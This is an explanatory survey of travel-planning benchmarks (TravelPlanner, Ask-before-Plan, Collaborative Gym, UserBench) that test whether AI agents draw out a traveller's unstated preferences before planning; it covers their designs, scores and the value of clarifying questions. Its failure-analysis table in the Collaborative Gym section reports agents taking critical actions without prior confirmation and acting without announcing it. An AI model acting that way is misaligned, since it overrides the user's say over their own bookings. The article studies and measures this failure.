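# Travel-planning benchmarks with hidden user preferences: do agents ask before they act?

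## The task: planning a trip when the traveller has not said everything

Travel-planning benchmarks with hidden user preferences test whether an AI agent finds out what a traveller wants before it plans or books the trip. The agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it either sends a message or calls a tool, such as a program that searches flights or lists restaurants. The traveller is usually simulated by software, most often a second language model, which is given a list of requirements and answers the agent's messages as a customer would. Researchers have published benchmarks of this kind since 2024.

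Suppose the request reads: "Plan three days in Chicago, leaving St. Louis on 14 March. Nothing too expensive." An agent can compare flights with the drive, list hotels and restaurants, and return an itinerary. But it cannot look up how many people are going, what "too expensive" means in dollars, whether they want Mexican food, or whether they refuse to fly. An itinerary with one plane ticket and a single bed may contain no errors and still be useless to a family of four. The request is underspecified, meaning it omits details that separate a good plan from a bad one. Each omitted detail on the simulated user's list is a hidden preference, which the agent can learn only through the conversation.

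### TravelPlanner, where the request is complete

Several of these benchmarks build on *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark that hides no user preferences. *TravelPlanner* replaces live travel services with a sandbox, a fixed database of nearly four million records. About 3.8 million of these are flights, and the rest cover distances between cities, about 9,600 restaurants, 5,300 attractions and 5,100 places to stay. The agent searches the records with six tools and keeps notes in a notebook tool. Since the data never change, every agent works from the same facts, and a script can check a finished plan against them.

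A request in TravelPlanner names an origin, a destination, dates, a party size and a budget. Trips last three, five or seven days. Three-day trips go to one city. For longer trips, the agent gets only a state and must pick two or three cities in it. Easy requests are mostly for one person with a budget. Medium ones are for two to eight people and add one requirement about cuisine, room type or house rules, such as a room that allows pets. Hard ones draw three requirements from a pool that also includes transport, such as "no flights". GPT-4 turned these fields into ordinary sentences. Twenty graduate students then wrote a working plan for each of the 1,225 requests, and the researchers reset each budget to fit what the human plan cost, because too many plans would have met a generous budget.

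The script checks thirteen things. Five are hard constraints, which a plan must meet or it fails: budget, room rule, room type, cuisine and transport. The other eight are what Xie and colleagues call commonsense constraints. Every item must exist in the database, nothing essential may be missing, each day's activities must be in that day's city, the route must make sense, no restaurant may repeat, no attraction may repeat, modes of transport may not conflict, and each stay must meet the lodging's minimum number of nights. The main score, the final pass rate, is the share of plans that pass every check that applies to them.

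The traveller never states the commonsense constraints, so one could say that TravelPlanner hides something after all. They differ from hidden preferences in one respect that matters here: they are the same for every traveller. A model can know in advance that a person cannot have lunch in Denver and Dallas at once, but it cannot know in advance that this person wants Indian food. (The line is a little blurry. Someone who likes the same café every morning would fail the rule against repeated restaurants, and Xie and colleagues concede that their list rests on their own consensus.)

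In TravelPlanner, the request contains everything particular to the traveller. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) accordingly describes the benchmark as single-turn planning under fully specified constraints. If the request does not mention cuisine, any cuisine will do. A real customer who does not mention cuisine might have no preference, or might have forgotten to give one. Later benchmarks bring back that ambiguity. Ask-before-Plan and Collaborative Gym withhold some details of a complete request from the agent, and the traveller in UserBench only hints at preferences.

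### Where TravelPlanner scores stand

In the first results, GPT-4-Turbo produced a passing plan for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when it had to search for information itself. When Xie and colleagues gave it the relevant records and it only had to plan, it reached 4.4%. In that easier mode it passed about 81% of the individual commonsense checks, but only 15% of its plans passed all of them. *CARL* (2026), a method for training models to attend to constraints, starts from the same pattern in newer models and attributes it to the models neglecting some conditions when there are many, even though they can satisfy each one alone.

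Scores have since risen nearly to the maximum, though how high depends on what is added to the language model. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which it practises the task and receives a reward for each level of checks its plans pass. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a much smaller model, after first showing it about 1,200 successful examples. Other papers divide the work. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives separate agents the jobs of searching, listing constraints, planning and checking, and *TriFlow* (2025) describes a staged pipeline that revises a plan up to eight times.

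The remaining systems rely partly on conventional software to make plans meet the constraints. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses only from options that have passed a filter for the budget and the other constraints. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) has a model write and recombine up to 800 candidate plans per request while a program identifies each plan's violations. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the planning entirely to software. The language model translates the request into steps and the steps into code that calls a constraint solver, a program that either finds a plan meeting every stated condition or proves that none exists.

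| System | Help beyond the search tools | Requests | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (Xie and colleagues) | none | test | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 (Zhu and colleagues) | none | test | 21.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (Choi and colleagues) | several cooperating agents | test | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Zhu and colleagues) | reinforcement learning | test | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Wu and colleagues) | examples, then reinforcement learning | test | 62.8% |
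| GPT-4o (Jeong and colleagues) | filtered options, step-by-step checks | validation | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o (*TriFlow*) | staged pipeline with revisions | validation | 91.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Hao and colleagues) | constraint solver | test | 93.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro (Lee and colleagues) | guided search with a plan checker | validation | 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the validation set has only 180 requests and the systems receive different inputs. Hao and colleagues also got 97.0% on the test set with GPT-4 by adding a step that sorts the request into fixed fields, but they report this figure separately because the field descriptions give the model extra information. The scores for unassisted models come from models that are no longer the strongest. Still, planning from a complete request in this sandbox has been close to solved since systems began using solvers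 and checkers.

That success depends heavily on the specification, the list of conditions a planner is told a plan must meet. Choi and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming either that all the travel information is at hand or that all the constraints are known in advance. The second assumption is the problem when preferences are hidden. A solver can detect a conflict between the conditions it is given, but not a condition that nobody wrote down. For example, given five-star hotels and a tiny budget, the system of Hao and colleagues identifies the conflict and suggests a change to the traveller. If the budget is left out, the problem becomes easier to satisfy, so the solver returns a plan sooner, with a proof that the plan meets every listed condition.

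Results on a newer benchmark, *TREK* (2026), suggest that meeting the traveller's needs is now harder than making a plan that can be carried out. GPT-5.6 gave a physically executable plan on 86.3% of the solvable tasks but met all the traveller's explicit and implicit needs on only 50.7%.

### What the agent sees and what the user holds

To study hidden preferences, researchers give the agent only the opening request and the tools, and give a simulated user the full list of preferences with instructions about when to reveal each one. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel booking, describes this setup in a notation that also fits most of the other benchmarks.

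The traveller has a goal *g*, such as booking a flight and a hotel, and a set of preferences *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}. The episode opens with a message *o*₀ from the traveller, who knows *g* and *P* but may not mention all of *P*. The unmentioned preferences are the hidden preferences, *H*. At each step *t*, the agent chooses an action *a*ₜ based on the history *h*ₜ, which contains everything it has received and done so far. It can act on the environment by searching or booking, and the database responds, or it can message the traveller, who replies based on *g*, *P* and the conversation so far. The response is added to the history, and the agent chooses again.

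The episode ends when the agent commits to an outcome *ω* (a finished plan or a set of bookings) or runs out of steps, in which case there is no outcome and the score is zero. Otherwise, a function *r*(*ω*, *p*ᵢ) scores how well the outcome satisfies each preference, from 0 to 1. A hard constraint scores either 0 or 1, while a soft preference, whose violation makes the plan worse but not unacceptable, can earn partial credit. *ACCORD* reports the average score over all preferences and a stricter measure, the share of episodes in which every preference scores 1.

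Decision theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent must act step by step without seeing the whole situation. Here the agent cannot see the records it has not yet looked up or the preferences in *H*. It can find the records by searching, but it can learn *H* only from the user. An agent could read all four million rows of a sandbox without learning that the traveller is bringing three children.

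At every turn the agent can ask the traveller a question, search, or give its final answer. The environment does little to push it toward asking. If the agent searches for a flight that does not exist, it gets no results and has a chance to notice its mistake. But if it searches for hotels with the wrong number of guests, it still gets a list of hotels, and nothing in the results shows that the party size was a guess. The agent is graded only after the episode ends, when it is too late to ask.

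Search results also affect which questions are worth asking. If every affordable place in Chicago offers only private rooms, asking about room type is useless because no answer would change the plan. But the question may decide the outcome if the affordable places are split evenly between private and shared rooms. An agent that searches first can ask fewer and better questions, though the search takes a few steps.

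### What a question is worth

A made-up calculation shows how much can hang on one question. Say the Chicago request leaves open the party size, the cuisine and the budget band. An agent that guesses gets the party size right with probability 1/2, the cuisine with probability 1/7 and the budget band with probability 1/3, and the three guesses are independent. (TravelPlanner has seven cuisines, hence the 1/7 for a blind pick. The other two figures are invented.) A plan made without asking then fits all three with probability

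1/2 × 1/7 × 1/3 = 1/42,

or about 2%. If the agent asks about cuisine and uses the reply, the 1/7 becomes 1 and the chance rises to 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, about 17%. The table compares the possible first questions, once for a benchmark that demands all three and once for a benchmark that gives a third of the marks for each.

| Illustration: first question | Chance that all three fit | Gain, if all three must fit | Gain, if each earns a third |
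|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/42 | – | – |
| party size | 1/21 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| budget band | 1/14 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| cuisine | 1/6 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Cuisine comes first under both scoring rules because it is the hardest of the three to guess.

Questions are not free. They take the traveller's time, and a traveller who faces ten of them may give up and book elsewhere. The rule is that a question is worth asking when its expected gain exceeds its cost to the user. In symbols, let *V*(*h*) be the expected score of the best plan the agent could submit given history *h*, let *h*′ be the history once the user has replied, and let *c* be the cost of the question in the same units as the score. Then the agent should ask when

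E[*V*(*h*′)] − *V*(*h*) > *c*,

where E averages over the replies the user might give. For a fully informative reply, the left-hand side is what textbooks call the expected value of perfect information, and *ACCORD* mentions it among the methods researchers already use to decide whether an agent should clarify or proceed.

The rule can mislead an agent that applies it to one question at a time. When all three preferences must fit, each answer raises the chance of success by more than the last: about 0.14 for cuisine, then 0.33 for the budget band, then 0.50 for party size. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, an agent that looks only one question ahead would find that asking about cuisine gains too little, and would ask nothing. Yet the three questions together carry a penalty of 0.6 and raise the chance of success from 1/42 to certainty, a gain of 0.98. The agent therefore has to compare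 the total gain from a series of questions with the total penalty. That penalty depends on whether the benchmark counts questions or turns, because three questions in one message may use up a single turn.

Real agents do better than blind guessing. "Nothing too expensive" is a clue to the budget, and an agent can sometimes hedge by choosing a plan cheap enough for the lowest budget band, since that plan also fits a higher limit. Asking about the budget is therefore less useful than it would be if the agent had to guess blindly. Asking about cuisine remains almost as useful, because the request contains no clue about it.

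### Noticing, asking and using the answer

The increase from 1/42 to 1/6 assumes that the agent notices that the traveller hasn't specified a cuisine, asks about it, and then books the right restaurant. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. The failed plan looks the same whichever is missing (an Italian dinner for someone who wanted Indian), so researchers have to examine the conversation as well as the plan to find out what went wrong.

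Noticing means recognising that the request leaves something open and that the gap matters. This is difficult because a traveller who doesn't mention cuisine may have no preference or may have one they haven't stated. An agent trained on complete requests has good reason to treat the cuisine as a free choice, while an agent that treats every omission as a gap asks too many questions.

An agent can detect that it has no budget figure and still assume $1,500 instead of asking. It can also ask a question that is too vague, such as "Do you have any other preferences?", which leaves the traveller to work out what the agent needs. A more specific question, such as "How many of you are travelling, and what is the most you want to spend?", gets two of the missing numbers in one turn.

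Agents can fail to meet a traveller's constraints even when they don't have to ask for them. Choi and colleagues tested this on Flex-TravelPlanner, a 2025 variant of TravelPlanner that leaves some constraints out of the request and supplies them in later turns. Most plans failed. An agent on the standard ReAct pattern, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, passed 26% to 30% of the two-turn versions and 15% to 17% of the three-turn ones. Their own system passed about 39% and 32% to 34%, respectively. Some of the decline from two turns to three probably reflects harder requests, because only a request with more constraints can be spread over more turns. In the original single-turn task, switching off their system's component that keeps an explicit list of constraints cut the share of plans meeting all the hard ones by 14.4 percentage points.

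An answer's content also affects how much it helps. Hao and colleagues tested their solver on 39 requests that no plan could satisfy, with simulated travellers who each refused to compromise on one point. It reached a workable plan in 76.4% of cases on average when the travellers explained their refusals, and in 70.8% when they could say only yes or no.

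## Ask-before-Plan and Collaborative Gym: details withheld from a complete request

Removing details from a complete travel request is a simple way to create known gaps, because the removed details serve as the answer key. Two papers did this to TravelPlanner requests. *Ask-before-Plan* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) removed details or made them unworkable, and wrote each conversation in advance. It mainly tests whether a model can tell that something is missing. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gave the removed details to a simulated user who talks with the agent while it works, and tests how good a plan the two produce together.

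The models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the test designs are now more useful than the scores, which show where this research began rather than what agents can do today.

### How Ask-before-Plan spoils a request

Zhang and colleagues first made TravelPlanner's requests more specific. Where an original request names a state and leaves the agent to pick the cities, their version lists the cities and the day of arrival in each. Then they added up to three problems per request. Some problems remove the origin, destinations, departure date, trip length, party size or budget from the text. Others keep a detail but make it impossible to satisfy.

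Ask-before-Plan uses its database to find details that make a request impossible. For lodging, it picks a combination of room type and house rule that nothing in the city offers, such as a shared room that allows pets. For cuisine, it picks one that no restaurant in any of the destinations serves. It also replaces destinations with cities that the traveller cannot reach from the previous stop, and adds bans on flying or driving that make the route impossible. For the budget, it adds the cheapest lodging to the cheapest transport, then subtracts between $10 and 10% of the total. If the cheapest possible trip costs $1,000, the traveller's budget is between $900 and $990. The request alone doesn't reveal this shortfall, so the sandbox includes a new tool that estimates the minimum cost of a trip.

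A tenth of the requests have no problems, and the rest are split evenly between those with one, two or three problems. GPT-3.5 rewrote each altered request as ordinary prose. The dataset has 1,000 dialogues for training and 1,000 for testing. The test dialogues contain 1,800 problems, of which 1,183 are omissions and 617 are impossible details. Only 20 of them concern cuisine.

That last figure follows from how the benchmark treats preferences the request leaves out. If a request does not mention lodging, cuisine or transport, the traveller has no hidden preference about them, and Zhang and colleagues tell the models so in their prompts. The agent therefore doesn't need to check whether a traveller who doesn't mention food wants Indian food, and the details the benchmark hides are more like blank fields on a booking form than a person's tastes.

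When one problem depends on another, they come up in a fixed order. The budget tool, for example, needs the origin, destinations, dates and party size to return a figure, so an agent cannot discover that the budget is too low until it knows those details. Zhang and colleagues drew the dependencies as a graph and sorted each request's problems so that every detail comes after the ones it depends on. Details of equal rank come in random order.

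GPT-3.5 then wrote both sides of the conversations. As the agent, it received the request and a note naming the problem, and wrote a question about it. As the traveller, it received a draft answer and reworded it naturally, in either a curt or a gushing tone ("can't wait to explore the vibrant streets of San Diego"). A keyword check confirmed that questions and answers mentioned the right detail, and people proofread a random 20% of the data. Of that sample, 87.2% passed, so about one item in eight had a question or reply that missed its target.

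### A search log that shows the gaps

The benchmark has three subtasks. In clarification, the model reads the conversation so far and a log of tool calls, determines whether the request still needs clarifying, and writes a question if it does. In tool learning, it produces the search calls that the conversation makes possible, with correct parameters. In planning, it writes the itinerary, and a script grades it with TravelPlanner's checks.

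Clarification-Execution-Planning, the system Zhang and colleagues built, assigns a separate agent to each subtask. The execution agent first calls every tool for which the conversation supplies the inputs. The clarification agent then reads the conversation and the results, and asks about one problem. After the traveller replies, the execution agent searches again, and the cycle repeats until the clarification agent finds nothing left to ask. The planning agent then writes the plan.

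Searching first shows which details the traveller has left out. Under the instructions, the agent may call a tool only when the conversation supplies every input, not when it has guessed one. A flight search requires a date, so if the traveller has given none, the log contains no flight search. According to the prompt, an uncalled tool means that one of its inputs is missing. An impossible preference shows up as a search with no matches.

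Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, as clarification and execution agents. At each turn in the training dialogues, the clarification agent saw the correct conversation and search log so far and learned to produce the correct judgement and question. The execution agent learned to write all its tool calls at once, and LLaMA-3-8B achieved an F1 score (which penalises both missed and superfluous calls) of 97.9 out of 100. Agents that called tools one at a time scored far lower. Letting them keep notes on their earlier mistakes from turn to turn raised GPT-3.5's score only from 24.0 to 24.7 and lowered Mistral's from 28.8 to 25.6. The planning agent was GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning.

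### Knowing when to ask

Zhang and colleagues report clarification accuracy as a "micro" average over turns and a "macro" average over dialogues. Their definition of macro leaves it unclear whether a dialogue with two right judgements out of three earns partial credit. Macro accuracy appears to count a dialogue only if the model judges every turn correctly, because partial credit would keep the two scores close together, and GPT-3.5 scores 47.0% micro and 16.9% macro.

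Two trivial strategies provide baselines for the scores. The 1,000 test dialogues contain 2,800 turns, of which 1,800 have a problem still to resolve and 1,000 are final turns with nothing left to resolve. A program that always answers "needs clarification" is therefore right on 64.3% of turns but gets no whole dialogue right, because it is wrong on every final turn. A program that never asks is right on 35.7% of turns and gets a whole dialogue right only in the 10% of dialogues that had no problem to begin with.

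| Method | Information used | Turns judged correctly | Dialogues with every turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask (calculated) | none | 35.7% | 10.0% |
| Always ask (calculated) | none | 64.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning about ambiguity first | conversation | 33.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-3.5, choosing between asking and not | conversation | 62.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | conversation and search log | 47.0% | 16.9% |
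| GPT-3.5, prompt with examples | conversation and search log | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Fixed rules | search log | 70.4% | 17.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, plain prompt | conversation | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | conversation and search log | 82.8% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, tuned | conversation and search log | 99.4% | 98.2% |

GPT-3.5's performance looks worse when compared with trivial strategies. When it reasoned about ambiguity before deciding, it scored almost the same as a program that never asks. When it chose between asking and doing nothing, it scored about the same as one that nearly always asks. With the plain prompt, it was right on fewer turns than a program that always asks, though it finished more dialogues without an error. A few fixed rules, which pick a ready-made question whenever a tool hasn't been called or a search comes back impossible, beat every GPT-3.5 prompt on single turns.

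The tuned LLaMA model made almost no mistakes about when to ask but was less reliable about what to ask. GPT-4 judged its questions to be on target in 85.8% of turns and 77.0% of dialogues, compared with 8.6% and 6.2% for GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt. An untuned LLaMA-3-8B, prompted with the conversation alone, got 80.7% and 75.5%. Tuning and the search log together therefore improved the model's ability to notice a problem much more than its ability to word a question about it.

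The judge was also oddly strict, because it had to decide whether a question asked *exclusively* for the detail at issue. A question about both party size and budget would probably fail, although it would spare the traveller a turn. The benchmark does not penalise extra turns, so combining questions does not improve an agent's score.

### What 99.4% shows

The near-perfect score is good evidence that a small model can learn, from 1,000 examples, to recognise a fixed set of gaps. I would not take it as evidence of much more, and neither should a company that plans to let an agent book trips. (A company's customers do not draw their omissions from a list of eleven.) 

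All eleven kinds of problem in the test set also appear in the training set, produced by the same deletions, database searches and GPT-3.5 prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not test the model on a kind of gap absent from training, which would have shown whether it had learned to look for missing information or had learned patterns specific to this generator.

The conversations also follow a prepared dialogue, so at each turn the model sees the correct history, whatever it said the turn before. If it asks about museums when it should have asked for the party size, the history at the next turn still contains a good question about the party size and the traveller's answer. In a real conversation, the party size would still be unknown, and the wasted question may confuse or annoy the traveller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge using a static user, and say they did so to keep a simulator's mistakes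 out of the evaluation. That is a fair reason, but the 98.2% for whole dialogues therefore measures a series of separate judgements, not how well the model steers a conversation from start to finish.

Later work suggests that models struggle in live conversation. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of clarification over several turns, found that most models did reasonably well on the first turn, much worse on the second, and worse still on the third. Most asked too few questions as the dialogue went on.

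Ask-before-Plan also asks the model directly whether a request needs clarification, yes or no. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models often recognise a query's ambiguity when asked to judge it, but rarely ask about it when they simply receive the query. Retrieved documents in the context made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the query was ambiguous. A travel-planning agent's context is usually full of search results, so the agent could score well on the yes-or-no question and still rarely ask the user anything.

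### Did the questions improve the plans?

Zhang and colleagues ran their whole system with and without the clarification stage, using GPT-3.5 to write the plans. The clarification agent's accuracy fell only slightly, to 97.3% of turns and 92.9% of dialogues, when it worked from the execution agent's searches instead of a correct log.

| Measure | With clarification | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Plans delivered | 98.8% | 93.3% |
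| Commonsense checks passed | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Hard constraints passed | 19.2% | 8.4% |
| Plans passing all hard constraints | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Plans passing every check | 0.1% | 0% |

Clarification more than doubled the share of hard constraints that the plans met, yet only one plan in 1,000 passed everything. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, cites this kind of framework as evidence that resolving key uncertainties early improves the plan. The partial scores support that claim, but the final pass rate is uninformative because GPT-3.5 was too weak a planner to turn good information into a valid trip. With clarification, its plans stayed within budget in 5.2% of easy requests. A simple greedy search program managed 99.7%, though none of its plans passed overall because it kept choosing the same restaurants. The value of asking would have been much easier to see if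 Zhang and colleagues had given the answers to a constraint solver like that of Hao and colleagues.

The gains also extended beyond the missing details. Among medium requests, the share of plans meeting the cuisine constraint rose from 8.4% to 32.8% with clarification, although very few requests had a cuisine problem. Knowing the destination probably helped the planner choose suitable restaurants. In one example, a traveller leaving Nashville doesn't give a destination. Without clarification, the plan keeps the traveller in Nashville for the first day, with a visit to the Country Music Hall of Fame, whereas with clarification the traveller flies to San Diego. However, plans met the minimum-nights rule less often with clarification (6.0% against 31.6% on easy requests), which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the extra text distracting the planner.

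The result also looks better than it should, because the planner received conversations from the prepared dialogues, with their well-aimed questions and clear answers, instead of the questions the tuned model had written. The comparison therefore measures how much the right answers help a planner, but leaves out the harm from badly worded questions.

### Collaborative Gym: a user who can edit the plan

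Shao and colleagues posted *Collaborative Gym* in December 2024 and published it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It covers travel planning, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. The travel task uses 102 medium and hard requests from TravelPlanner's validation set. The agent receives each request without its hard constraints, such as the budget or a special lodging requirement, and GPT-4o simulates a user who knows them.

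Unlike in Ask-before-Plan, a request that says nothing about lodging may therefore come from a traveller who insists on a place that accepts pets. The agent gets no hint of this requirement, and no tool call fails because of it. The agent has to think of asking, or wait for the user to bring it up.

The agent and user share a text editor that holds the plan. Each can edit the plan, search the sandbox, message the other, or wait. They don't have to take turns, so the user can send three messages in a row, or rewrite Tuesday's plan while the agent looks up flights for Friday. Since a language model does not watch a screen, the software notifies it of changes. The software notifies both sides when either edits the plan and after a long silence, but it sends search results only to whoever searched and messages only to their recipient. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), which reuses the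 protocol unchanged, describes communication as optional, since the agent may act on the plan without sending a message first.

After each notification, the simulated user chooses to answer a question, offer feedback, work on the task directly, do nothing, or end the session. This is more lifelike than a prepared dialogue, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A plan may respect a budget limit because the agent asked about it, the user mentioned it unprompted, or the user opened the editor and swapped the hotel. The plan looks the same in all three cases, so the score measures the agent and user together.

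Shao and colleagues score the outcome in two parts. The delivery rate is the share of sessions that end with something in the editor within 30 steps. Task performance, which they calculate only for delivered plans, is the average of TravelPlanner's commonsense and constraint pass rates. This average is much more lenient than TravelPlanner's own final pass rate, which gives no credit to a plan with any violation.

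For the process, they collect satisfaction ratings from real users on a five-point scale and calculate what they call initiative entropy. A language model labels each message according to whether it takes the initiative, by directing the work or by establishing something that both sides need to know. If *p* is the agent's share of those messages, the score for a pair is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

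which is 1 when both sides lead equally and 0 when one side does all the leading. With three quarters of the initiative on one side, it is 0.81. The labels agree only moderately with those of human annotators.

An agent can score high on initiative entropy without asking before it acts. In one real session about a week in London, the agent ran nine searches and drafted an itinerary before the user had sent a message. The user then asked for business class with a flat bed, and later explained that the seven days had to include the travel there and back. The agent's main attempt to learn what the user wanted was to ask, twice, whether there was anything to adjust. The session's initiative entropy was still 0.994, nearly the maximum. For one of the two kinds of initiative, the labelling model's instructions count concrete questions but exclude requests for clarification. The measure is therefore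 useful for seeing who led the work, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent drew out the user's preferences.

### Working together against working alone

Shao and colleagues compared fully autonomous agents, which received the request and could not contact the user, with two kinds of collaborative agent. The basic kind had messaging and waiting added to its list of actions. The other first decided whether to send a message, act on the task or wait, then chose the exact action. One worked example in the prompt for this decision shows an agent that has asked a traveller about dates and places and is waiting for the reply.

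The table shows the travel results for the autonomous agents and the agents with the extra decision step. The last two columns show delivery multiplied by performance, so an undelivered plan counts as zero.

| Model | Alone: delivered | Alone: performance | With user: delivered | With user: performance | Alone: combined | With user: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 0.591 | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
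| GPT-4-turbo | 98.0% | 0.615 | 85.3% | 0.703 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 0.577 | 94.1% | 0.682 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.5% | 0.646 | 70.6% | 0.707 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

When they delivered a plan, all four models produced better ones with a user than alone. Claude's score rose the most, by 0.105. If the commonsense half of its score stayed the same, its plans met about 21 percentage points more of the hidden constraints. But all four models also delivered fewer plans with a user. If undelivered plans score zero, only Claude does clearly better with a user, and GPT-4o does slightly worse.

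More than a quarter of GPT-4o's sessions in this condition ended with an empty editor, but none used up the agent's 30 actions, so the action limit cannot explain the lost plans. Shao and colleagues blame poor communication and coordination more generally. The extra decision step raised Claude's delivery rate from 67.7% to 94.1%, but GPT-4-turbo's fell from 93.1% to 85.3%, and the rates for GPT-4o and Llama hardly changed. With every model, the step led to initiative being shared more evenly between agent and user, and GPT-4o's entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.90. The agents had evidently been able to talk to the user without the extra step, but had mostly not considered doing so.

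Much smaller models have since come close to GPT-4-turbo's result with the extra decision step. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on customer-service conversations, then tested them on *Collaborative Gym* without any training on it. Depending on the training method, the agents delivered 77.5% to 83.3% of the travel plans, with a performance of 67.0 to 70.4 out of 100.

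### Real travellers

Shao and colleagues also recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need for one of the three tasks, paid them $8 an hour to work with the GPT-4o agent, and collected 50 sessions for each task. The travellers planned their own trips, with live web and map searches instead of the sandbox. They had no assigned list of constraints to conceal, so their hidden preferences were the ones they had not typed.

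Every session with human participants produced a plan, compared with 73.5% of the same agent's sessions with the simulated user. Shao and colleagues credit the participants, who made sure the work got done. About a quarter of the participants' actions were their own searches or edits. They rated the plans at 0.788 on a scale from 0 to 1 and their satisfaction with the collaboration at 3.78 out of 5. In 86% of cases, they preferred the joint plan to one an autonomous agent made from their opening request (95% confidence interval 76% to 96%).

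This is the most encouraging result in either paper because it comes from people judging their own trips. They usually preferred a plan made with them to one made from their opening message. It is unclear how much of that preference came from the agent's questions, because the travellers also volunteered requirements and changed the plan themselves. They may also have favoured the plan they had worked on. Testing an agent that could receive messages but not ask questions would have separated these effects.

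Removing enforced turns seems to have helped a little. Twenty professional travel planners used the same agent with and without enforced turns. They rated their satisfaction 3.95 without them and 3.55 with them, and 70% preferred the version without them. Everyone used the turn-taking version first, so practice could explain some of the difference.

### Where communication failed

Three of the researchers read 150 sessions with real users and 150 with simulated ones, across all three tasks, and marked what went wrong. Communication failed in some way in 65% of the real sessions and 80% of the simulated ones. Problems with situational awareness, such as forgetting what the user had said earlier, affected 40% and 47%.

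| Failure | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| No progress updates or notice of completion | 33% | 27% |
| Acting without confirming or announcing it | 29% | 46% |
| Critical action without prior confirmation | 18% | 8% |
| Repeating questions despite earlier answers | 13% | 26% |
| Not asking when the request was ambiguous or insufficient | 11% | 5% |
| Asking broad, unspecific questions | 5% | 3% |

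The apparent rarity of failures to seek clarification doesn't show that the agents asked simulated users enough questions, because every simulated travel request lacked its hard constraints by design. The annotators presumably marked the cases where a question was obviously needed. If nothing in the conversation mentions pets, an agent that doesn't ask about them makes no visible mistake. Catching that omission would require checking the outcome for each hidden constraint.

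The repeated questions matter as well, because asking is of little use if the agent forgets the reply, and each repetition tries the traveller's patience. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) measured user effort in sessions from the real-user version of *Collaborative Gym*, including 112 on travel. It counted the length of the user's messages in full and the agent's at half weight, since reading is quicker than writing. Among travel plans of the same top quality, the session that required the most effort took about 70 times as much as the one that required the least. Longer travel sessions tended to produce somewhat better plans, but the correlation was weak (0.27).

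Imai and colleagues then ranked the sessions by quality minus cost and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. In the top quarter, 44% of the agent's turns contained a probing question, against 27% in the bottom quarter, and users had to correct misunderstandings far less often. This fits the idea that early questions save work later. But the agents averaged 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups, and the ranking favours short sessions, so the same number of questions makes up a larger share of the turns in the top quarter. The difference in corrections is harder to explain this way, but easy trips would also need fewer corrections. As Imai and colleagues say, testing whether early questions help would take an experiment that prompts or trains some agents to ask early and compares the results.

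## UserBench: preferences given only as hints

The traveller in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) answers questions with hints, whereas a traveller in Ask-before-Plan or Collaborative Gym can name a budget when asked. If the agent asks about layovers, the UserBench traveller might mention a packed schedule, and the agent has to work out that only a direct flight will do.

Researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois released UserBench in July 2025. Its agents pick a flight, a hotel or a restaurant from prepared lists instead of writing itineraries, so most of the difficulty lies in learning what the traveller wants. UserBench also records whether the agent asked about each hidden preference (active elicitation) or the simulated user volunteered it after the conversation stalled (passive elicitation). Collaborative Gym's score could not distinguish between these cases.

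### How a test trip is made

The trips cover flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. Qian and colleagues collected 82 preferences in 24 categories, such as a direct flight or a king-sized bed. They paired these with 902 indirect phrasings, an average of 11 per preference. Each phrasing has to imply its preference clearly without stating it.

Each trip combines preferences at random, and the digits in its name give the number of preferences for each aspect of the trip. Travel-223, for example, has three aspects, with two, two and three preferences. The patterns in the test set range from Travel-22 (easy) to Travel-444 (hard). The opening message to the agent contains the basic facts of the trip and the list of things to book. It ends with a request for the cheapest option that satisfies the traveller's preferences, but does not name any of them.

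The paper gives the size of the test set as 417 trips in the text and 471 in a table. The correct figure is almost certainly 471. The three difficulty tiers contain 118, 201 and 152 trips, which add up to 471, and a follow-up by the same group, *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also lists 471. Each trip has 2.5 aspects on average.

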